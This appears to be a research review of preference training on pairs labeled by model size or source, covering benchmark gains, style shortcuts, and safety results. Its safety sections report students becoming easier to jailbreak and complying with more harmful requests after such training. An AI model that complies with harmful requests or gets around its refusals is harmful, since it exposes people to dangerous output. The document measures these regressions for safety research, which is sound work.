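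Whether the favored source gives the safer answer depends even more on which models are compared. DPO made the Mistral model's preferences much more informative about safety, but in Geng and colleagues' main Qwen pair, the larger model was easier to trick into unsafe answers than the smaller one. A developer who wants to use source labels for safety therefore has to rank the generators on safety tests first, and that ranking may be the reverse of the one for math.

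## Does training on size-labeled pairs make models more capable?

Training on size-labeled pairs usually improves a model, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to six points on a set of benchmarks. Researchers also disagree about whether these pairs work as well as judged ones. Geng and colleagues compared the two kinds on two students and found little difference. Curci and colleagues tested seven other students, and judged data from many generators worked better on average for each.

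### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues first checked whether a model can learn from answers worse than its own. They took UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4 scores answers from many models, and removed the answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. SFT on the chosen answers in the remaining pairs cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The labels came from a judge rather than from model size, so this result is about DPO in general.

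Their bold-heading test reduced the difference between the two answers to a single feature. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote answers with an exact number of bold headings, and a program checked the count. The same model then trained on those answers:

| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
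| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |

The model normally wrote more than three headings, so training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two made it write far more than either, until it turned nearly every word into a bold heading. If quality works the same way, a student can become better than both of the models that generated its training pairs, but DPO can exaggerate a formatting habit just as easily.

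The next experiment used source labels. It trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

The reversed run shows that whether DPO on these texts helps depends on the labels. It doesn't show what the student learned from the correct order, because reversing the labels reverses the differences in both quality and style.

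### Matching a judged dataset

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had finished supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO on several datasets built from the Tülu 3 prompts:

| Preference data | Average on eleven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
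| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers with GPT-4o's labels | 62.9 |
| Judged Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The best size-labeled dataset matched the judged Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The model trained on size-labeled pairs scored 0.4 points higher, but that lead is too small to show that size labels are better, especially since Geng and colleagues reported the best of five training runs with different random seeds. The Tülu 3 developers also picked their best run.

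More than a third of the gain over the starting model came from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Style may have contributed to that rise, even though the benchmark corrects for length. Without AlpacaEval 2, the models trained on the size-labeled and judged datasets both average 66.1.

The next largest gains were on MATH (31.2 to 42.6) and TruthfulQA (46.8 to 57.7). The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was better than the student on both, so these gains don't show that a student can learn from two weaker models. IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, provides better evidence. Both Qwen models scored below the student on it, yet the student's score rose from 71.3 to 78.6. The Llama pairs also raised the student's GSM8K score by 5.5 points, although the larger Llama model scored slightly lower than the student did before training.

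The run with GPT-4o's labels is the cleanest comparison between source labels and content labels, because it used the same answers as the run with size labels. The results were similar except on AlpacaEval 2, where the student trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse. Its answers were about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o's labels were more biased toward longer answers than the size labels were.

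However, this comparison doesn't show that source cues are harmless, because both students may have learned the same ones. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on about four in five pairs, so a student could predict most of GPT-4o's labels by recognizing the larger model's answers.

Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from the Allen Institute for AI. Pairs from the same two Qwen models raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, and the judged OLMo 2 data raised it to 54.8. The size-labeled data also helped when they replaced DPO with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model. Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average rose to 62.4.

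### How different should the generators be?

To find out which pairs of generators work best, Geng and colleagues tried all 21 combinations of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale, and the researchers defined the quality delta as the difference between two models' average scores. Students improved more as the delta grew, up to about 0.55 points. Beyond that, a larger delta didn't help.

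Three combinations did worse than their delta would predict. Preferring the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the smallest one helped less than expected, perhaps because the chosen answers were much weaker than the student's own. The 72-billion-parameter model's answers made the student worse when paired with either the 32-billion or the 14-billion model's. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones.

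They also compared DPO with SFT on the chosen answers alone. SFT helped only when those answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more as that model got larger. Making the chosen answers better than the student's own added little to DPO's gains. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the student more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. This comparison favors DPO somewhat, because the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on strong answers.

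Training can fail even when the generators aren't too strong. The ZeroSearch pair in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* made its student worse, although both generators were weaker than the student. A developer can measure the quality delta before training, but a suitable delta doesn't guarantee that the student will improve.

### Olmo 3 and long reasoning

For Olmo 3 Think, DPO on size-labeled pairs succeeded where more SFT on the larger Qwen model's reasoning had failed. *Olmo 3* gives these scores for the 7-billion-parameter version:

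| Benchmark | What it tests | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 67.8 | 75.1 | +7.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General chat | 43.9 | 50.6 | +6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition math | 57.6 | 62.7 | +5.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 69.6 | 74.6 | +5.0 |
| PopQA | Facts, many about obscure subjects | 20.8 | 24.7 | +3.9 |
| HumanEvalPlus | Short programs | 88.2 | 91.4 | +3.2 |
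| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 45.8 | 48.6 | +2.8 |
| OMEGA | Varied math problems | 37.8 | 40.5 | +2.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 57.9 | 60.6 | +2.7 |
| AGI Eval | Exam questions | 77.2 | 79.1 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 74.9 | 74.8 | −0.1 |
| MBPP+ | Short programs | 63.2 | 63.0 | −0.2 |
| BigBenchHard | Mixed reasoning | 84.1 | 83.7 | −0.4 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 30.0 | 28.3 | −1.7 |
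| MATH | Competition math | 94.4 | 92.4 | −2.0 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 77.9 | 75.9 | −2.0 |

The average gain on these sixteen benchmarks is 2.2 points. Many of the gains are on hard problems whose answers a program can check, so the model didn't just learn to please a judge. The losses on MATH and IFEval are larger than the usual variation between test runs, which the developers measured at 0.3 and 0.9 points.

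The 32-billion-parameter version's average score rose by almost the same amount. Its MATH score didn't fall, but it also got worse at following instructions, dropping 3.3 points on IFEval and 2.6 on IFBench. Both versions more than recovered these losses during later reinforcement learning, which included training on precise instructions. The developers found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

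These scores compare each model only with its own starting point, so they don't show whether judged reasoning pairs would have worked better. Olmo 3 Instruct trained on both size-labeled and judged pairs, and its developers found that the two kinds complemented each other. This suggests that each kind taught the model something the other didn't, but the judged pairs also came from a wider range of generators, so the benefit may have come partly from the variety of answers.

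### What matters in a reasoning pair?

*Decomposing the Delta* examines size-labeled reasoning in more detail. Its student was Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, and the training prompts were math problems. The weaker generators came from s1, a family of open reasoning models. The student solved 61.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, the 7-billion-parameter s1 model 18.5%, and the 3-billion-parameter one 4.8%.

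SFT on the larger s1 model's answers made the student worse at math, but DPO on the size-labeled pairs improved it. The improvement was about as large as from DPO on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, where a checker had confirmed that the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one wrong. This agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that weak pairs can replace strong ones.

The researchers then kept using the 3-billion-parameter s1 model to generate the rejected answers, but used increasingly capable models to generate the chosen ones. The student's math scores hardly changed, perhaps because it was already good at math. Its science and programming scores rose steadily, even though the training data contained only math problems. The researchers attribute this to a widening gap in reasoning quality between the chosen and rejected answers. But changing the model that generates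 the chosen answers also changes their style, so the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of reasoning quality.

In another experiment, the researchers varied whether the answers were correct. Nemotron-4B generated both answers in every pair, so there was no source label for the student to learn. All four combinations, even preferring incorrect answers to correct ones, raised the student's average math score from about 71.1 before training. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones raised it the most, to 73.0, and preferring one incorrect answer to another raised it the least, to 71.9. They conclude that much of what the student learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from the final answer.

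That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the reversed pairs. A wrong answer probably contains worse reasoning on average than a right one, so learning to prefer wrong answers should have made the student reason worse. When both answers were correct or both incorrect, the design gave no reason to expect the chosen answer to be better. So some of the improvement may have been unrelated to the labels. The researchers also kept the best-performing version from each training run, which could make every combination look slightly better than the untrained student.

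To find out which aspects of reasoning mattered, they had an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- whether it used the facts and constraints in the problem correctly
- whether its overall strategy made sense
- whether each step followed from the previous one
- whether its calculations were accurate
- how little irrelevant or repetitive text it contained

They selected the pairs with the largest difference in each quality and trained a separate student on each selection. Selecting for steps that followed logically gave the most consistent results. Training on 5,000 selected pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500. On hard math problems, for example, the student trained on the full set scored 60%, and every student trained on 5,000 pairs scored within 0.65 points of that.

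The case for this quality is weaker than the ranking suggests. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest difference in step-by-step logic, 87% were also among the 1,000 with the largest difference in overall strategy, so the experiment barely separates the two. The researchers compared their selections with the full dataset but not with 5,000 pairs picked at random, which might have worked just as well.

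### When judged data worked better

Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from a judged OLMo 2 preference dataset and replaced all the answers with size-labeled pairs from two models. They trained each student on about 128,000 pairs and chose the training settings using separate validation data.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B generated the first size-labeled pairs. Training on judged data raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 0.5 to 3.8 points across six finished chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training on size-labeled data produced smaller gains than judged data in three of the models and lowered the scores of the other three, by as much as 3.0 points for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat.

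They then tried four more pairs of generators on four of these students, and all five pairs on OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the Allen Institute had designed the original dataset for. The last column below is calculated from their results for the four chat models.

| Training data | Chosen answer longer | Change for OLMo2-1B-SFT | Average change for four chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged, many generators | 55.3% | +4.80 | +2.54 |
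| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.5% | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.7% | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.8% | −0.44 | +0.95 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87.0% | −0.53 | +0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.7% | −0.88 | +0.46 |

Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the five size-labeled datasets changed its score by an average of −0.14 points. The chat models usually improved a little, but the judged data beat the size-labeled data in 18 of the 20 combinations of student and generator pair. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B-Instruct, which gained only half a point from the judged data.

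Curci and colleagues argue that the students learned source cues at the expense of quality. Part of their evidence is *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs for which a student's implicit DPO reward is higher for the chosen answer. Students trained on size-labeled data predicted their labels better, with reward accuracy about 27% higher than that of students trained on judged data, but they performed worse on benchmarks.

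Source cues would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the datasets. The answers of a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion one may differ so much in quality that the correct label is obvious. A judge also labels less consistently than a size rule does, which makes its labels harder to predict. Reward accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Length was an easy cue in three of the five datasets. The larger Gemma model's answer was longer in 87% of pairs, by a median of 723 characters, although the two models scored almost the same on GSM8K (80.7% and 79.5%). A student could therefore predict those labels much better from length than from whether a math answer was correct. But length doesn't explain which datasets failed. Training on the OLMo 2 pairs, which had little consistent difference in length, made OLMo2-1B-SFT worse, while training on the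 Qwen pairs, which had a large difference, improved it slightly.

Curci and colleagues therefore looked at other aspects of style. They described answers to GSM8K problems by eleven formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols around the final answer, but not by length. They then used a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers using only these features. On AUROC, the ranking measure used in the X-ray studies, guessing scores 50%. The classifier scored 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another.

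These figures show that formatting could reveal the labels on grade-school math problems, where answers tend to follow a fixed format. They don't show how easily formatting would reveal the labels in the rest of the dataset, or whether the students relied on it. Some of the features may also reflect quality. For example, if only the larger model puts its final answer in the requested format, that is partly a difference in how well the two models follow instructions.

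### Why do the results differ?

The closest comparison is between the two OLMo 2 students, which had both finished SFT but not preference training and trained on OLMo 2 prompts. Geng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student gained 5.0 points on average from size-labeled data, while Curci and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter student gained nothing. Different benchmarks don't explain this, because on Geng and colleagues' versions of the four benchmarks used for the smaller student, the larger one gained about 6 points from size-labeled data and 7 from judged data.

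The prompts are also an unlikely cause, since judged answers to the same prompts helped the smaller student. The remaining possible causes are the student's size, the generators, how they produced answers, and the training settings.

The smaller student may have been too weak for three of its datasets, all of which made it worse. It scores 51.9% on GSM8K. OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which wrote the rejected answers in two of those datasets, scores 67.5%, and the model that wrote them in the third, the Gemma dataset, scores 79.5%. DPO may have pushed the student away from answers better than its own, as Geng and colleagues suspect happened with their largest Qwen models. In their OLMo experiment, by contrast, the model that wrote the rejected answers was weaker overall than the student, and the model that wrote the chosen answers was stronger.

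This can't be the whole explanation, because the four chat models in the table also score lower on GSM8K than the models that generated the rejected responses, yet their average scores rose slightly after training on the same three datasets.

The two groups also treated unfinished answers differently. Curci and colleagues discarded any answer that reached the length limit. Geng and colleagues' rejected answers probably included some that repeated themselves until they reached the limit, so their students could learn to avoid this failure. If much of the benefit came from learning this, size labels would work less well on data without such answers.

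Training settings may have mattered too. Curci and colleagues found that size-labeled data often caused severe losses at higher learning rates, so they also tried lower rates than they used for the judged data. Lower rates change the model less, which leaves less room for improvement. Geng and colleagues used similarly low rates but smaller batches, which gave their students at least three times as many updates. Geng and colleagues also tuned the amount of data in their main experiments. The Olmo 3 developers found that stopping early was important.

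One pair of generators, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, appears in both the favorable and the unfavorable evidence. Training on its outputs raised Olmo 3 Think's average by about 2 points but OLMo2-1B-SFT's by only 0.67. The Olmo 3 developers had the Qwen models write out their reasoning, while Curci and colleagues turned reasoning off. Olmo 3 Think was also a much stronger student, and its developers tested it on harder problems. Both students improved, so the results don't contradict each other, but Curci and colleagues also tested a judged dataset, and it worked much better.

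That judged dataset differed from the size-labeled ones in that its labels came from a judge and its answers came from many models. Geng and colleagues' run with GPT-4o's labels suggests that the labels make little difference when the answers stay the same. The variety of models may therefore explain more of Curci and colleagues' result than the judge does. Having a judge relabel their size-labeled pairs and then training the same students again would test this directly.

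Such a test still wouldn't show whether style caused the poor results. To find out, researchers would have to remove the stylistic differences from a size-labeled dataset, keep the difference in quality, and retrain the student. None of these experiments did this. Curci and colleagues consider it impractical for a large, varied dataset, because the relevant features differ between subjects and nobody can list them all in advance. It would be easier on a narrow dataset such as GSM8K, where a program can check the answers and they have already identified eleven formatting features to control.

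## Do source-labeled pairs make models safer?

Source-labeled pairs haven't reliably made models safer. Students that learned to prefer a stronger model's answers to their own became much easier to misuse than students trained on judged pairs. Pairs of answers from two other models, labeled by model size like those used for Olmo 3, have had smaller and less consistent effects.

### Preferring a stronger model's answers to the student's own

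*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of building preference pairs for safety training. The students were six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each student went through SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples, then DPO on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which several language models wrote the answers and people labeled which were better.

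Three of the seven datasets used source labels. In these, the rejected answer was the student's own, and the chosen answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger model in the student's family, or from the SafeRLHF dataset. In the SafeRLHF version, a person had preferred the chosen answer to another answer in that dataset, but nobody had compared it with the student's.

For three other datasets, a reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. The answers came from the student alone in one dataset, from all six students in another, and from 11 models (the six students, GPT-4o and four larger models) in the third. The last dataset kept SafeRLHF's original pairs and human labels.

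Wang and colleagues tested the students with 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a request counted as successful only if the response got a 5. The last column below is calculated from each student's results.

| Chosen answer over rejected answer | Basis of the label | Requests that succeeded, Llama-3.1-8B | Average for six students |
|---|---|---|---|
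| SafeRLHF's chosen answer over student's | Source | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's over student's | Source | 56% | 54% |
| Larger model's over student's | Source | 50% | 55% |
| Best over worst from six students | Reward model | 26% | 28% |
| Best over worst from 11 models | Reward model | 30% | 22% |
| SafeRLHF's original pairs | Human | 27% | 26% |
| Best over worst of student's own | Reward model | 16% | 14% |

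With only 100 requests, a rate near 50% could easily be off by 10 percentage points, so small differences for a single student mean little. But for all six students, every source-labeled dataset led to more successful requests than any content-labeled dataset. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts from another safety dataset, the students trained on their own ranked answers were again the safest.

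The paper gives no scores for the students before DPO, so it is unclear whether the source-labeled pairs made the students less safe or only improved their safety less than the other pairs did.

GPT-4o's ratings may also overstate the harm. Given a request for a malicious program, a student trained on a larger model's answers described what the program should do but wrote no code, and GPT-4o rated that response a 5. The student trained on its own ranked answers refused the same request.

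Average performance on general benchmarks hardly depended on how the pairs were built. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56% to 58% on five tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. However, these scores come from separate training runs on general prompts, so they don't show how the safety training affected general ability. The averages can also hide larger differences on individual tests. One Mistral student trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own scored 37% on MMLU and 50% on TruthfulQA, compared with 47% and 39% when trained on the original judged pairs.

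### Did the students learn a shortcut?

Wang and colleagues argue that the source-labeled pairs, which prefer GPT-4o's answers to the student's, taught the students superficial differences between the two models' answers instead of safe behavior. They base this on a comparison with pairs of the student's own answers ranked by the reward model.

With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With pairs of the student's own answers, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, but its scores for the student's own chosen and rejected answers overlapped. Across all students and datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that very similar answers give too weak a signal, while very different ones let the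 student rely on style.

This is good evidence that the students could have used a shortcut, but it doesn't show that they did, because a real difference in safety can also be easy to detect. If GPT-4o refused every harmful request and the student complied with every one, a simple classifier could tell their answers apart by looking for refusals, and learning that difference would make the student safer.

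The loss can also get close to zero without a change in behavior when there is only one generator. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a 1-billion-parameter Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. All three failed, including one that used pairs the model had generated itself. According to the report, DPO can appear to train perfectly without changing what a model does, particularly when the model has a strong tendency to comply and the dataset is small.

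Wang and colleagues tried to identify the shortcut by removing three possible cues from the pairs that prefer SafeRLHF's answers to the student's:

| Change to the pairs | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Match the average length of chosen and rejected answers | 49% |
| Remove stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Keep only pairs that GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

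None of the changes helped, and with 100 requests, even the rise to 60% could be due to chance. The paper concludes that more complex, hidden factors must be responsible.

The results make it unlikely that length, formatting or relevance alone caused the problem, but they don't rule out a shortcut, because each change removed only one cue. Sun and colleagues' classifiers could identify the source almost as well without formatting, so a student could probably have recognized its own answers here too. Wang and colleagues don't report whether their classifier found the altered pairs harder to separate.

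Wrong or uninformative labels could also explain the poor results. The students had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so some of their rejected answers were probably refusals. If the chosen answer was less safe, the label was wrong. If both answers were refusals, the label carried no information about safety, but DPO still made the student's own way of refusing less likely. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the chosen answer was safer, a figure that would help show how much of the problem came from bad labels.

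### Was the problem the labels or the source of the answers?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. But their most successful method differs from the source-labeled ones in two ways. The student model generated both answers, and a reward model chose between them. Either difference could have made the student safer.

The human-labeled pairs help separate the two explanations. They have the same chosen answers as the pairs that prefer SafeRLHF's answers to the student's, but their rejected answers also come from SafeRLHF. The student trained on none of its own answers, yet the average success rate was 26%, compared with 57% when its own answers were always rejected. So a student doesn't need on-policy data to do much better than it does with these source labels.

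The pooled datasets support the same conclusion. Most of their answers came from other models, but a reward model chose between them. Switching from source labels to these datasets produced two-thirds to four-fifths of the improvement gained by switching to the student's own ranked answers. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require training only on the student's answers.

This still doesn't prove that more accurate labels were responsible. Pooling also makes it harder to predict the label from a model's style, and picking the best and worst of six or 11 answers can widen the difference in safety between them. A cleaner test would keep the same GPT-4o and student answers and use the reward model's scores to label the better one. Wang and colleagues describe such a dataset but report no results for it.

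The remaining advantage of using only the student's own answers depends on how safety is measured. Wang and colleagues also used a simpler test, which counts a request as successful if the response contains no standard refusal phrase. On this test, students trained on the 11-model pool did better than those trained on their own ranked answers in five cases and equally well in the sixth. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate, since a response can be harmless without containing a standard refusal. One Mistral student trained on its own answers failed 68% of the time on the phrase test but only 3% according to GPT-4o. On both measures, however, the 11-model pool produced safer students than any source-labeled dataset.

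Some developers now combine on-policy answers with content labels. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained on pairs of their own answers, which a judge scores from 1 to 5 for safety. The chosen answer must score above 3 and at least one point higher than the rejected one. This removes pairs in which both answers are unsafe or equally safe, which a source rule would keep.

### Pairs from two other models

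None of the source-labeled datasets in *More is Less* used the most common form of the size rule, in which two other models generate the answers and the student generates neither. Geng and colleagues tested this form on six safety benchmarks. Three measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests, and three measure whether it resists *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. Their main student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, got these average scores (higher is safer):

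| Preference data | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Judged Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |

The student still refused unsafe requests about as often as before, but it generally became easier to jailbreak. Training on the judged data also made it easier to jailbreak, and did so more than training on two of the three size-labeled datasets. Source labels therefore can't be the only cause. Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts, which all four datasets share.

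One proposed explanation for the largest drop is that the larger Qwen model resists jailbreaks less well than the smaller one (57.6 against 71.1). This doesn't explain the Llama result. The larger Llama model resisted jailbreaks better than the smaller one (80.5 against 74.4), but training on its answers still lowered the student's score by 8.1 points. Choosing a safer model to generate the preferred answers may help, but it doesn't guarantee a safer student.

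These losses are hard to compare with those in *More is Less*, because the students, prompts and tests differed. Unlike the pairs in *More is Less*, Geng and colleagues' pairs never directly trained the student to reject its own answers, which may matter because it made them less likely to penalize the student's existing refusals.

### Conflicting results for Olmo 3

Each of Olmo 3 Think's pairs has an answer from Qwen3-32B as the preferred one and an answer from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. About 6% of the prompts came from safety datasets. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average safety score from 65.8 to 67.7 and the 32-billion-parameter version's from 64.8 to 65.3.

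An outside audit found the opposite for the smaller version. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter models at each stage of training. They used 1,200 prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark and 436 from another called SORRY-Bench, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide whether each answer was unsafe. The table shows the change from before DPO to after it:

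| Model | Olmo 3 safety average (higher is safer) | Unsafe answers, AILuminate | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 65.8 to 67.7 | 13.8% to 18.2% | 8.9% to 12.2% |
| Think 32B | 64.8 to 65.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 to 89.9 | 4.8% to 8.9% | 3.0% to 5.3% |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 to 88.9 | not tested | not tested |

Latif and colleagues didn't test whether the changes at the DPO stage were statistically significant. When they ran one model twice with the same settings, its rates differed by less than one percentage point. By a rough calculation, the 4.4-point rise for Think 7B on AILuminate is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller rise on SORRY-Bench could be. When scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, Think 7B also complied with more harmful requests after DPO (46.3%) than before (34.9%).

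The Olmo developers and the auditors used different tests, so both sets of results could be right. Geng and colleagues' student model maintained its performance on one kind of safety test while getting worse on another. A small rise in an overall average is therefore weak evidence that size-labeled pairs made Olmo 3 Think safer.

The results for Olmo 3 Instruct are weaker evidence about source labels, because its data combined size-labeled and judged pairs. On the developers' own safety average, its 32-billion-parameter version scored 92.1 before DPO and 3.2 points lower afterward. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers in most of the size-labeled pairs, scored 81.6. Olmo 3 Think started slightly below Qwen3-32B, which scored 69.0 when it wrote out its reasoning. A student may lose more safety if it is already safer than the model whose answers it learns to prefer, but four results can't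 establish this.

The size rule probably favored the safer generator for Olmo 3 Think. In the audit, Qwen3-0.6B gave unsafe answers 52.8% of the time when reasoning, while the 8-billion-parameter version did so 20.0% of the time. Latif and colleagues didn't test the 32-billion-parameter version, but it is unlikely to be less safe than the smallest one. The increase in unsafe answers may instead have come from the ordinary prompts that made up most of the data. On those prompts, the larger model's answer is usually better because it does more of what the user asked. A student that learns to do this may also comply more fully with harmful requests. Judged data could have the same effect, which would fit the losses Geng and colleagues measured with the Tülu 3 data. Training the same student with and without the ordinary prompts would test this explanation.

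## What carries over when a model copies a stronger one?

Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers is the simplest use of a source label, because it treats everything the stronger model wrote as good. In 2023, models that copied ChatGPT picked up its style but little of its knowledge. Later models that copied a stronger model's written-out reasoning became much better at mathematics.

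### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers believed that open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations and answers. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

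Benchmarks gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31 and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations and answers | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Style carried over much better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 81% afterward. A second answer from ChatGPT itself also used a list 83% of the time. One imitation model's explanation of a reinforcement learning method had the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's, but was completely wrong.

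Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the models had learned style, not content. The drop on Natural Questions is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the benchmark accepts only exact matches, so a chatty answer can fail even when it contains the right fact. Training on short questions and answers may have helped partly by teaching the expected format. Better evidence is that adding varied ChatGPT data didn't improve accuracy on any of the paper's benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge and programming, while using a larger base model did.

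### Copying written-out reasoning

A reasoning model's written-out working, or *reasoning trace*, gives a student model much more to copy. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 17,000 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 16.7% (5 of 30 problems) to 56.7% (17 of 30).

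*Olmo 3* gives scores for DeepSeek's own version of this experiment, a Qwen model of the same size that learned from R1, alongside Alibaba's ordinary chat version:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary Qwen 2.5 | Qwen trained on R1's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 15.7 | 70.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| PopQA | Facts, many about obscure subjects | 28.0 | 26.7 |
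| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General chat | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The two models differ in other parts of their training, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the result is nearly the reverse of the one from 2023. The student is far better at hard problems and far worse at pleasing a judge, but it again makes no progress on obscure facts. A trace shows a method that applies to many other problems, whereas the answer to a factual question teaches only that fact.

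Li and colleagues also got similar results when they updated fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, which suggests that the student mostly learned to use knowledge it already had. But it also picked up R1's habits, such as frequently using "Wait, but" and "Alternatively".

### Does the content of the reasoning matter?

Developers usually keep only traces that reach the correct answer, so they label the data by content as well as by source. To find out what a model learns from the traces, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them in various ways. They also tried an equal number of traces that reached wrong answers.

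| Training traces | Average on four math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |

The results show that copying a reasoning style isn't enough. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as before and wrote answers nine times as long, yet it scored below the untrained model. The evidence is weaker for the paper's conclusion that structure matters and content doesn't, because the order of the steps in an argument is part of its content, and randomizing every digit ruined the student's performance.

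A larger experiment also found that students lose little accuracy when the answers they copy are wrong. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 math problems 16 times each. They trained some students on its 22,222 correct attempts and others on its 25,778 incorrect ones. On math benchmarks, the students trained on incorrect attempts were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. They also improved on the problems they had trained on. One 4-billion-parameter student went from about 13% to 34.6% correct on those problems, although every solution it trained on was wrong.

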